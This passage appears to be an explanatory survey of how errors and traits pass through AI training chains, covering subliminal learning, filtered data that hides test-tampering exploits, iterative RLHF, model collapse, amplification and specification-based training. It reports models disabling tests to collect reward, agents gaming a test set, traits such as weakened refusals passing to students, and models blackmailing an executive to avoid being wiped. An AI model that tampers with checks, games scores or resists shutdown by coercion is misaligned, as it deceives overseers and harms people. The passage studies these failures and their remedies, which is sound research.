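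For example, in a model with two weights, a and b, the preference for owls depends on a, and the numbers the model writes depend on a + b. Training the teacher on owls raises its a by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only on those numbers. Gradient descent raises its a and b by 0.05 each to match them, so the student acquires half the teacher's increase in preference for owls. If the student had different starting weights, its numbers would differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and those differences would dominate its update.

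The theorem gives the direction of a single step but not its size. The language-model experiments used many steps, sampled text and filters, and the main owl teacher was following an instruction rather than retrained, though retrained teachers gave similar results. A small image classifier with ten outputs for the digits and 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning fits the theorem more closely. A student trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise became good at recognising handwritten digits if it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

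### Whether the effect depends on adapters

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect in language models comes from a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, and the rank r is the dimension they share. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

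The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with adapters of many sizes. The table shows how often the student named its teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

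The effect rose and then fell as the adapters grew, and it disappeared when the team trained all the weights. This may be because a large adapter can learn the teacher's number patterns directly, while a smaller one has to reuse directions that also affect animal preferences. The effect also depended on the prompt. A student with a rank-32 adapter, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% of the time with an empty one. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect.

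These experiments show that transfer of simple preferences is fragile in some open models. Calling the effect an "artifact" goes too far, since it also appeared in the image classifier, which used no adapters. Nief and colleagues did not test misalignment. The most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they could not examine because its methods are undisclosed.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, a 2026 study of AI research agents, the agents also found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased, but their results suggest a somewhat different explanation. They restored a failed transfer at rank 128 by training adapters only in the model's early layers, so the signal must still have been in the data when the larger adapters failed to pick it up.

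*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found little decline with rank in students based on Qwen3-VL. The teacher's preferred answer gained 3.87 nats of log-probability at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. Students with all their weights trained on a cat-loving teacher's output still generated cats more often than the original model. This study used ten times as many number sequences, and it measured log-probability, which is more sensitive than counting sampled answers. A gain of 3.42 nats makes an answer about 31 times as likely, but an answer that started at one in a million would still rarely appear in samples.

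The effect can also change a student's safety behaviour through ordinary text. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by varying amounts, then used its answers to harmless questions to train students with the same base model. They measured the rise in each student's unsafe answers relative to a student of the unaltered teacher, and divided it by the teacher's own rise. This ratio reached 0.32 for Llama 2 and 0.61 for Qwen2.5. With Llama 2, the student changed very little until the teacher's refusals were badly weakened. The study used only rank-16 adapters and 100 test prompts. The teachers' answers may also have differed in visible ways, such as tone, so the transfer may not have been entirely hidden.

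The evidence shows that subliminal transfer is a real risk when teacher and student share a base, but developers can't predict how large it is. The risk applies when a developer uses earlier checkpoints of a model to restore its lost skills, because the checkpoints and the model share a base. Distilling a large model into a small one with a different base mostly avoids it.

### Exploits that pass the filter

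Other unwanted behaviour is visible in the training data, but developers miss it because they filter for the wrong thing. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with *Countdown-Code*, a task in which a model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original problem, and the researchers used it for evaluation alone.

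They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, had passed by tampering with the files. The filter could not remove them because it used the same test they had bypassed.

On harder tasks, such a filter can concentrate the exploits. If a teacher solves 10% of problems honestly, cheats on 1% and fails the rest, cheating makes up 9% of the solutions that pass. In practice the share could be higher, since o4-mini tended to cheat when it could not find a solution.

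Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight models without an imitation stage, and only two learned to exploit the test. They then trained the other models on the filtered solutions before reinforcement learning. All of these models still began reinforcement learning with an exploitation rate near zero. Within 100 steps, some had started to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually did so on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so the outcome depends heavily on the student.

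Imitation had supplied the rare examples of tampering that reinforcement learning needs to build on. Reinforcement learning then favours tampering because a student that can solve 40% of problems honestly earns an average reward of 0.4 by trying and 1 by tampering. The form of the exploit also seems to have come from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had found an exploit without imitation changed the target number.

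The problem started sooner when more of the examples were contaminated. In sets of 2,000 solutions, the team replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest ones with exploits. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a rate of about 80% with all three sets, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the other two.

The students also exploited tests on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor classed as exploits rose from 3% to 38% over the two stages. The students wrote code tailored to the visible cases instead of disabling the tests as they had before, so they had learned something more general than one exploit.

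Removing the exploits before imitation worked best. It kept the exploit rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning and produced the highest true reward of any remedy, about 0.78. It requires a reliable check of each solution, but only once. Penalising tampering during reinforcement learning also worked and preserved honest performance. A strict warning in the prompt stopped the exploits but reduced the true reward to zero.

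The same kind of filter could harm the assistant that should admit when it is unsure. Suppose its teacher is given 1,000 hard questions and answers 300 correctly without guessing. Of the other 700, it admits doubt on 400 and guesses on 300, getting 60 right. A filter for correct answers keeps 360 responses, of which one in six is a lucky guess, and removes every admission of doubt, leaving the student no examples of the behaviour its developers wanted.

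### Checks to run on a student

The checks below start with those that need no training and end with those that need an extra run.

1. Find out whether teacher and student share a base model, and test the teacher's behaviour as well as its skill. If they share a base and the teacher has an unwanted trait, cleaning its text may not be enough. Correct the teacher or replace it.
2. Inspect a sample of the filtered data using a different standard from the filter's. For code, compare the files before and after. For factual answers, count the hedges. Exploits need to come out before training starts, and missing hedges suggest that the filter has removed good behaviour along with bad answers.
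3. After distillation, run the same behaviour tests on the teacher, the original student and the new one. A student that is worse than both has probably lost earlier training, so look at the prompt format and any borderline examples. A student that has moved towards a badly behaved teacher has probably inherited the fault.
4. Repeat those tests in every prompt format and language that users will encounter. A failure in only some of them suggests that the student's good behaviour depends on particular cues. Use enough prompts, because a fault that occurs in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 of them. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to 5%.
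5. Compare the student's confidence with its own accuracy. Overconfidence suggests that it has copied the teacher's certainty. Hedging on questions it gets right suggests that it has copied the teacher's wording without learning when to use it.
6. If the cause of a fault is still unclear, train a control student on the same prompts with answers from a teacher that lacks the fault. If both students get worse, suspect the prompts or the training method. If only the original student does, the fault came from its teacher's answers.
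7. Before a full run of reinforcement learning, do a short one and track a true score that plays no part in training. If the reward rises while the true score stalls or falls, repeat the run from a student that never saw the teacher's data. If the gap disappears, distillation planted the exploit. If it remains, the reward itself needs fixing.

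## Repeating the chain over many generations

Many developers repeat the chain, using a finished model's answers or judgements to train the next model. An error in one generation therefore becomes part of the next generation's training signal. Over many generations, how much of the error each generation passes on matters more than how large the error was at the start.

### When errors fade, persist or grow

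Let eₙ be the size of an error in generation n, such as the number of percentage points by which an assistant's confidence exceeds its accuracy. Suppose each generation inherits a fraction c of the previous error and adds a new error b:

eₙ₊₁ = c · eₙ + b.

If c is below 1, the error levels off at b/(1 − c). If c = 1, it grows by b every generation, and if c is above 1, it grows exponentially. The table starts from an error of 1 and sets b = 1.

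| Fraction inherited (c) | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |

c can fall below 1 only if each generation gets information relevant to the error from a source other than the previous generation's output. This information can come from new human labels, original data, automatic checks or pretrained weights. Optimisation can push c above 1, for example when a policy turns a slight bias in the raters' labels into a large one.

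New errors that point in random directions partly cancel. With c = 1, the typical error then grows with the square root of the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is about 10 times the error added in one generation, instead of 100 times.

### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

One reason to repeat the chain is to prevent overoptimisation of a fixed reward model. In iterative RLHF, developers periodically collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. This should keep c low, because the new labels cover the answers where the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this method can fail.

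Write θ for the policy's weights, φ for the reward model's weights, and J(θ, φ) for the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. Let φ*(θ) be the weights the reward model reaches after retraining on that policy's answers. The full effect of a small change in the policy is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which measures how different answers would score under the current reward model. The product after the plus sign measures how those answers would change the reward model at its next retraining, and how that would change the policy's score. Standard algorithms leave out this product, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering.

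Suppose the reward model overrates confident answers about obscure history. The policy cannot distinguish this error from real quality, so it writes more such answers. Retraining the reward model then lowers their scores, but the policy has already moved towards them, and it soon shifts to another subject with sparse labels. The paper calls this cycle alignment collapse and argues that retraining on such answers reinforces the errors. However, its step-by-step account seems to show the reward model correcting each error too late rather than reinforcing it. A reward model trained only on recent answers may also forget earlier corrections, allowing old errors to return.

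The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. Computing the term exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers approximate it by how much training on an answer would change that answer's own score. If the reward model learns by squared error, the policy then maximises

r(y) − γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖².

U(y) is the answer's true value, ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how easily training changes its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. For example, with γ = 0.5 and ‖∇r(y)‖² = 1, an answer that scores 5 but is worth only 2 gets a corrected score of 3.5, so it ranks below an answer whose score and true value are both 4.

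Nobody knows U(y) for real answers, so a second version of the method infers the reward model's error from its last update. If retraining lowered the model's preference for an answer, the model had probably been overrating it.

A foresighted policy can still behave badly. The exact formula credits an answer for raising the scores of all the policy's answers, so the policy could gain by writing a few answers that lead the reward model to overrate the rest. The approximation removes most of this incentive because it counts only an answer's effect on its own score.

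Gauthier and colleagues first tested the method in simulations with a known objective. In one simulation, the policy chose 50 numbers, of which only three affected the true value. Standard training increasingly exploited the other 47 and the true value fell, while the corrected version ended close to the best possible choice. In another, the reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples. Standard training failed here too, but widening the network's layers from 32 to 256 units largely solved the problem. Keeping every past sample also brought standard training close to the optimum, but keeping the last 500 did not reliably help. A wider network or a full sample history may therefore prevent much of the collapse without any foresight.

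The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B stood in for human judgement. Finally, Qwen3.5-9B compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

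| Comparison | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the frozen model's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction inferred from score changes, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Frozen model's preferences, against score changes | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% figure overstates what a developer could expect, because that version used the stand-in for human judgement every time it chose an answer. The stand-in also rated answers by the probability it assigned to their text. Since the policy started from the same model, the correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty. The version that infers the error is the fairer test, and its advantage was small. The experiment did not compare either version with the original model, so it does not show that standard training had made the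 answers worse.

The published examples are mixed for the assistant that should admit when it is unsure. The version with access to the frozen model's preferences avoided several confident mistakes, but it also declined to name the United Arab Emirates on a question that the version with standard training answered correctly. The judge had instructions to penalize confident falsehoods, so some of the wins may reflect a greater tendency to decline.

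### Training on earlier models' text

Keeping old data also matters when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality declined, a process they called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of the accumulating error. A finite sample misses rare content, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit.

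Sampling alone can eliminate a rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers are hedges, and each generation learns the exact frequencies in 100 answers sampled from the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no hedges, and once they are gone they cannot return. Hedges eventually disappear in 99% of runs, and in the other 1% the assistant ends up hedging every time, so the average hedging rate across many runs stays at 1%.

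Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that the result depends on throwing the old data away. A simple case shows why. Each generation estimates an average from batches of n values with variance σ². If every new batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the estimate's variance after T generations is Tσ²/n. If the batches accumulate, batch T makes up only 1/T of the data and adds just σ²/(nT²) to the variance. The total is then

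(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65 · σ²/n,

however many generations follow.

Later studies disagree about how well accumulating data protects against collapse. According to the survey in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some confirm that the error levels off, even when each generation trains on only a sample of the accumulated data. Others argue that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data.

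Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of real data. In the example, the variance after ten accumulated batches is 1.55σ²/n and has nearly stopped growing, but it is about 15 times the 0.1σ²/n that ten real batches would give.

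The share of real data also matters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% qualitatively changes the outcome. In the recursion, if a fraction α of each generation's data is fresh and real, c falls to 1 − α, so random errors do level off. At 1%, though, the typical error levels off at about seven times the error of a single generation, compared with 2.3 times at 10%. In one simulation in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the generated distribution kept spreading out even with 10% real data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic case, in which real data keeps arriving but makes up a shrinking share of the total, and counts the rounds until performance falls below a threshold.

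The real data must also be relevant to the behaviour being preserved. Human-written text can preserve an assistant's knowledge of rare facts, but it doesn't show which questions that particular assistant gets wrong.

### When each student becomes the next teacher

In repeated distillation, even a perfect copy of the teacher's text may not be enough, because each student may be less capable than its teacher. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, model this for refusals. R is the probability that a model answers an ordinary request, and S is the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. They define

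K = ln[R/(1 − R)] + ln[S/(1 − S)].

K measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and it is zero if the model treats them alike. A general shift towards refusing raises S and lowers R but leaves K unchanged. For example, K is 4.3 both when R = 95% and S = 80% and when R = 80% and S = 95%. The same formula could describe an assistant that should answer when it knows the answer and decline when it doesn't.

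The model makes two main assumptions about distillation. Before training, each student has a fraction 1 − a of its teacher's K, and a is larger when the student is much smaller. Distillation then adds an amount that depends on the teacher's behaviour and on γ, the strength with which training pulls the student's decisions towards the teacher's. When that pull is weak,

Kₙ₊₁ = (1 − a) · Kₙ + 4γ · (Rₙ + Sₙ − 1).

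In the simplest case, where every model is equally good at answering and refusing, each generation multiplies a small K by 1 − a + γ, so the ability survives if γ is greater than a. For example, if a = 0.1 and the first teacher is right 88% of the time on both kinds of request, then with γ = 0.15 accuracy rises to 90% after ten generations and levels off at 93%. With γ = 0.05, it falls to 75% after ten generations and eventually to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

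The starting point matters more if the students have a strong leaning before distillation, such as refusing more than 79% of all requests, hazardous or not. For some values of a and γ, the students then keep the ability to tell requests apart only if the first teacher's K is above a threshold. One chain could therefore keep this ability while another with identical training loses it, because the first chain began with a slightly better teacher.

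The assumption about the untrained student is doubtful, because a student's ability before distillation usually comes from its own pretraining, not from its teacher. If every student started with the same positive K, the ability could never fall to zero, however weak the pull. The model also treats the teacher's and student's evidence as independent when adding them, which lets accuracy rise above the first teacher's. Models with similar pretraining share many errors, so the model probably overstates that gain. It also leaves out subliminal learning, which could pass other traits down a line of models with a common base.

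The only test on real data uses a single model, which another team had trained to produce a special refusal token. That team varied the threshold for refusing, and Du and colleagues calculated K at each threshold. K averaged 3.47 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so it stayed nearly constant as R and S changed. This supports the trade-off between answering and refusing, but nobody has tested the predictions about successive generations.

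### Amplifying a weak overseer

Distillation usually needs a teacher that can already do the task. Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal for training a model on tasks that no available person or model can do or judge directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the procedure. A person H receives a hard question, breaks it into easier ones, passes these to copies of the current model Aₙ, and combines the answers. This is the amplification step. The next model then learns to produce the combined answer directly:

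Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

At first the person does nearly all the work. Once the model can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those. If this continues, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person.

Systems that learn board games use a similar loop, but every game ends in a win or a loss, which provides an outside check. Iterated amplification has no such check, so the standard for a good answer exists only in how the person divides questions and combines answers.

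Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program took the person's place and always broke questions up correctly. The experiment therefore shows only that the loop can be stable when the overseer makes no mistakes.

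### Whether alignment survives each step

The safety argument works by induction. If Aₙ is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, then the person working with copies of Aₙ should be aligned too, and so should the model distilled from them. Each step has to preserve alignment. If each step has a 1% chance of destroying it and nothing can restore it, it has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 steps.

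In 2018, Stuart Armstrong objected in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that "preserving alignment" is not well defined. A spam filter may be harmless only because it can only sort messages. Each new model takes on larger tasks and has more options, so showing that it is still safe on the old tasks is not enough. Armstrong also argued that because every step relies on imperfect local criteria, the whole process is a random walk with no reason to end somewhere good.

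Selection could make the errors systematic. Suppose a person asks several copies for a plan and takes the first plan that seems acceptable. Distillation then favours models that quickly produce plans the person will accept, and Armstrong suggests that a few more rounds could make them very good at manipulation. Even if the copies don't conspire, the person may approve a biased answer without noticing if the copies share the bias and also write the summaries the person relies on.

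Defenders reply that the model only has to learn corrigibility, which means trying to help its users while keeping them in control, rather than learn human values exactly. A commenter on Armstrong's essay explains the hope that corrigibility is easier to learn and more tolerant of error. A slightly mistaken but corrigible model would still help people find and fix the mistake, which would bring c below 1. The same commenter warns that this hope may be false.

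Another defence is to break a large task into many small, understandable questions that the person can inspect to find where an answer went wrong. This helps during amplification, but distillation discards the breakdown, and the trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

*Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) lists possible failures, including errors that amplification makes worse and that nobody can easily control. One commenter pointed out that alignment matters most in extreme situations, which early tests cannot reproduce, so even the first step might fail unnoticed. Another proposed an experiment on a system like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself. The rules of the game decide who won, so the player cannot influence its judge. The experiment would let the player's outputs affect the judge, to see whether training becomes unstable.

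The dispute over self-correction continues. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, from December 2025, compares the idea to ordinary trial-and-error engineering and argues that the idea is misleading. Trial and error works well for failures that people can see, but much less well for a model whose mistakes look like good answers.

The long-run error rate depends heavily on how many wrong subanswers the overseer catches. Suppose each answer relies on five subanswers, any uncaught wrong subanswer spoils the answer, and 1% of answers go wrong for reasons other than a wrong subanswer. If the overseer catches 90% of wrong subanswers, c is about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the error rate levels off at 2%. If the overseer catches 70%, c is about 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the error rate reaches 12% by the fifth generation. It eventually levels off near 69%, because uncaught mistakes increasingly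 fall in answers that are already wrong. Nobody has measured these quantities for realistic tasks. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but the overseer would catch far fewer of the errors that come from a misconception it shares with the model.

### Weak-to-strong training

Researchers can study one hand-off of this kind directly with weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 using a small model in place of the human overseer. The small model labels examples, a more capable model trains on the labels, and researchers test whether the student outperforms its teacher. It can if it learned during pretraining what the labels lack.

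Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

The measure can be used to estimate what might happen over many generations. Suppose each new model could score five points higher than the last if trained on correct labels, and each student becomes the next teacher. If every student recovers the same share p of the gap, a fraction c = 1 − p of the shortfall is passed on each generation, and the shortfall settles at 5(1 − p)/p points. That is about 17 points at p = 0.23 and about 0.2 points at p = 0.97.

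Those two values come from an experiment at Anthropic, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000.

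The score of 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they were optimising against the test set. Some picked lucky random seeds or worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time. Results on other data are a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

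The gains did not carry over to production. The team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full report lists it with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too slight to correct much. The team suspects that it asked for them poorly, since it tried only a forced choice between A and B. The result still shows that weak-to-strong training depends heavily on what the strong model already knows and on whether the method can draw out that knowledge.

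In August 2026, Anthropic reported a more successful attempt to have a weaker model help train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, after more than 50 attempts, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The method used just over 2,000 training examples.

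Public benchmarks, rather than Sonnet 5's own judgement, determined which methods worked, so every attempt received information from outside the loop and the hand-off was not purely weak-to-strong. The benchmarks are still proxies, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The full report also cites an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can miss their errors.

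## Giving later stages the original objective again

Passing a signal from stage to stage cannot add information about what people want, but a developer can go around the chain. A specification is a written statement of how a model should behave and, ideally, why. If a late stage learns from a specification S as well as from the labels Y, then, leaving the pretrained weights aside, the limit on what its output Z can reveal about people's wishes X becomes

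I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, S) = I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y).

The last term is the information about people's wishes that the specification adds to the labels. It is zero if the specification only repeats what the labels contain, and it can be large for situations that no rater saw.

### Where chat training ran out

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind in Anthropic's own training. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that it is about to be wiped and finds evidence that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed him.

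The team considered whether its rewards had accidentally encouraged this, or whether it was a side effect of training for other abilities. It concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's harmlessness training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. When used as an agent, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

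Two observations support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the Claude character rather than to the model. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misbehaviour, which would not be expected if the rewards were causing it. But that run used only harmlessness tasks, so it is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities had contributed.

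A simple change to the chat tasks helped a little. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), without changing the users' requests. The tools were of no use for these requests, but the model still improved faster on the dilemmas.

### Test-like cases and advice to users

The team first tried the obvious remedy of training Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas structured like the test. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

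| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which the model behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the model's values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' prompts | – | 2% |
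| Advice, without rewriting the answers | – | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone taught the model surprisingly little, even when the examples were very close to the test. The researchers produced a second, better set of answers by having Claude write them with instructions about ethics and openness in the system prompt, then deleted those instructions before training. The model declined to misbehave in both sets, but in the second it usually explained why.

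In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to answer thoughtfully. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. After drafting each answer, Claude rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. This rewriting applies the written objective again, and most of the benefit seems to come from it, since the data hardly helped without it. The paper describes no such rewriting for the test-like dilemmas, so the 28-fold reduction in tokens may be due as much to better answers as to the switch from acting to advising.

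Training on test-like dilemmas also did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which probe for many kinds of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. Once a developer trains on cases like the test, a good score is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and the developer can no longer rely on the test to reveal misalignment.

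However, targeted training can generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents tune training methods against public benchmarks for ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents optimised several benchmarks at once for each failure, which may have made narrow fixes harder to find than with a single family of dilemmas.

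### Documents that describe the wanted conduct

A developer can also teach the specification through documents like those used in pretraining, where models learn most of their knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about its constitution, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, and trained a base model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. They then trained it on a small set of generic chats to restore the question-and-answer format. They also added fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, with narration that explains why the AIs act as they do. They did not aim any of the stories at blackmail.

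The documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related series of runs, the rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. Turning the same documents into chats taught the constitution's content less well. The researchers suspect that a model learns facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant recites unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

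Model Spec Midtraining, published in May 2026, uses documents to influence what a model learns from later examples. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and chat training, the model trains on synthetic documents that set out its specification and the reasons behind it. It then trains on chats that demonstrate the behaviour. The order matters because examples usually fit more than one principle, the same ambiguity that produces goal misgeneralisation. If every example shows an assistant hedging on a medical question, the model could learn to hedge when it is unsure or to hedge whenever the subject is medicine. Training on a document beforehand can make the first lesson more likely.

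Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of desirable traits, generated documents about a Gemini that has them, and then added chats that showed the traits without naming them. The tests were deliberately unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a therapist while another model, posing as a client, tries to get the therapist to confirm its delusions. In another, an auditor has five turns to get the model to violate a given trait. The chats improved the results on every alignment test. The documents improved most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats, and general ability stayed about the same.

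Reaching this result took weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's other skills. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic that knowing the traits leads to showing them, because their models' recall of the constitution rose and fell with their scores on the blackmail test. However, much of the variation came from how many documents each model was trained on, and more documents could raise both scores without one causing the other.

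### Whether the effect survives later training

Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small model through reinforcement learning. The versions already trained on the constitution documents started ahead of the baseline and stayed ahead. This was a gentle test, though, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harsher test. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs make good choices and the text explains why. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that make bad choices, and a third on neither set. All three then went through imitation and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

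On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the copy that had read about good AIs did no better than the one that had read about bad AIs, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On tests of agents, all three averaged about the same. Reading about bad AIs sometimes gave the better result. OpenAI tentatively suggests that any text on the subject makes alignment failures more noticeable to the model, which may then learn good behaviour faster.

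The two collections were about equally large, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference from Anthropic's result. OpenAI's documents showed invented AIs making single choices, while Anthropic's described one character and its principles at length. The later training also differed, and neither study varied the documents' contents and the later training separately. OpenAI's experiment also had a control that Anthropic's lacked. Anthropic compared its documents with no documents, so some of its gain could have come from the topic rather than the constitution.

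### Reasoning from a written specification

Labels written by an AI judge may follow a detailed policy, but the model that trains on them sees only the verdicts. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that the policy itself is then lost to the model, which has to reconstruct it from examples. The method named in its title has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
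2. Put the relevant part of the safety specification in the system prompt, and have the model reason about a request and answer it.
3. Delete the specification from the prompt, keep the best results according to a judge that can see it, and train the model to imitate both the reasoning and the answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that also sees the specification.

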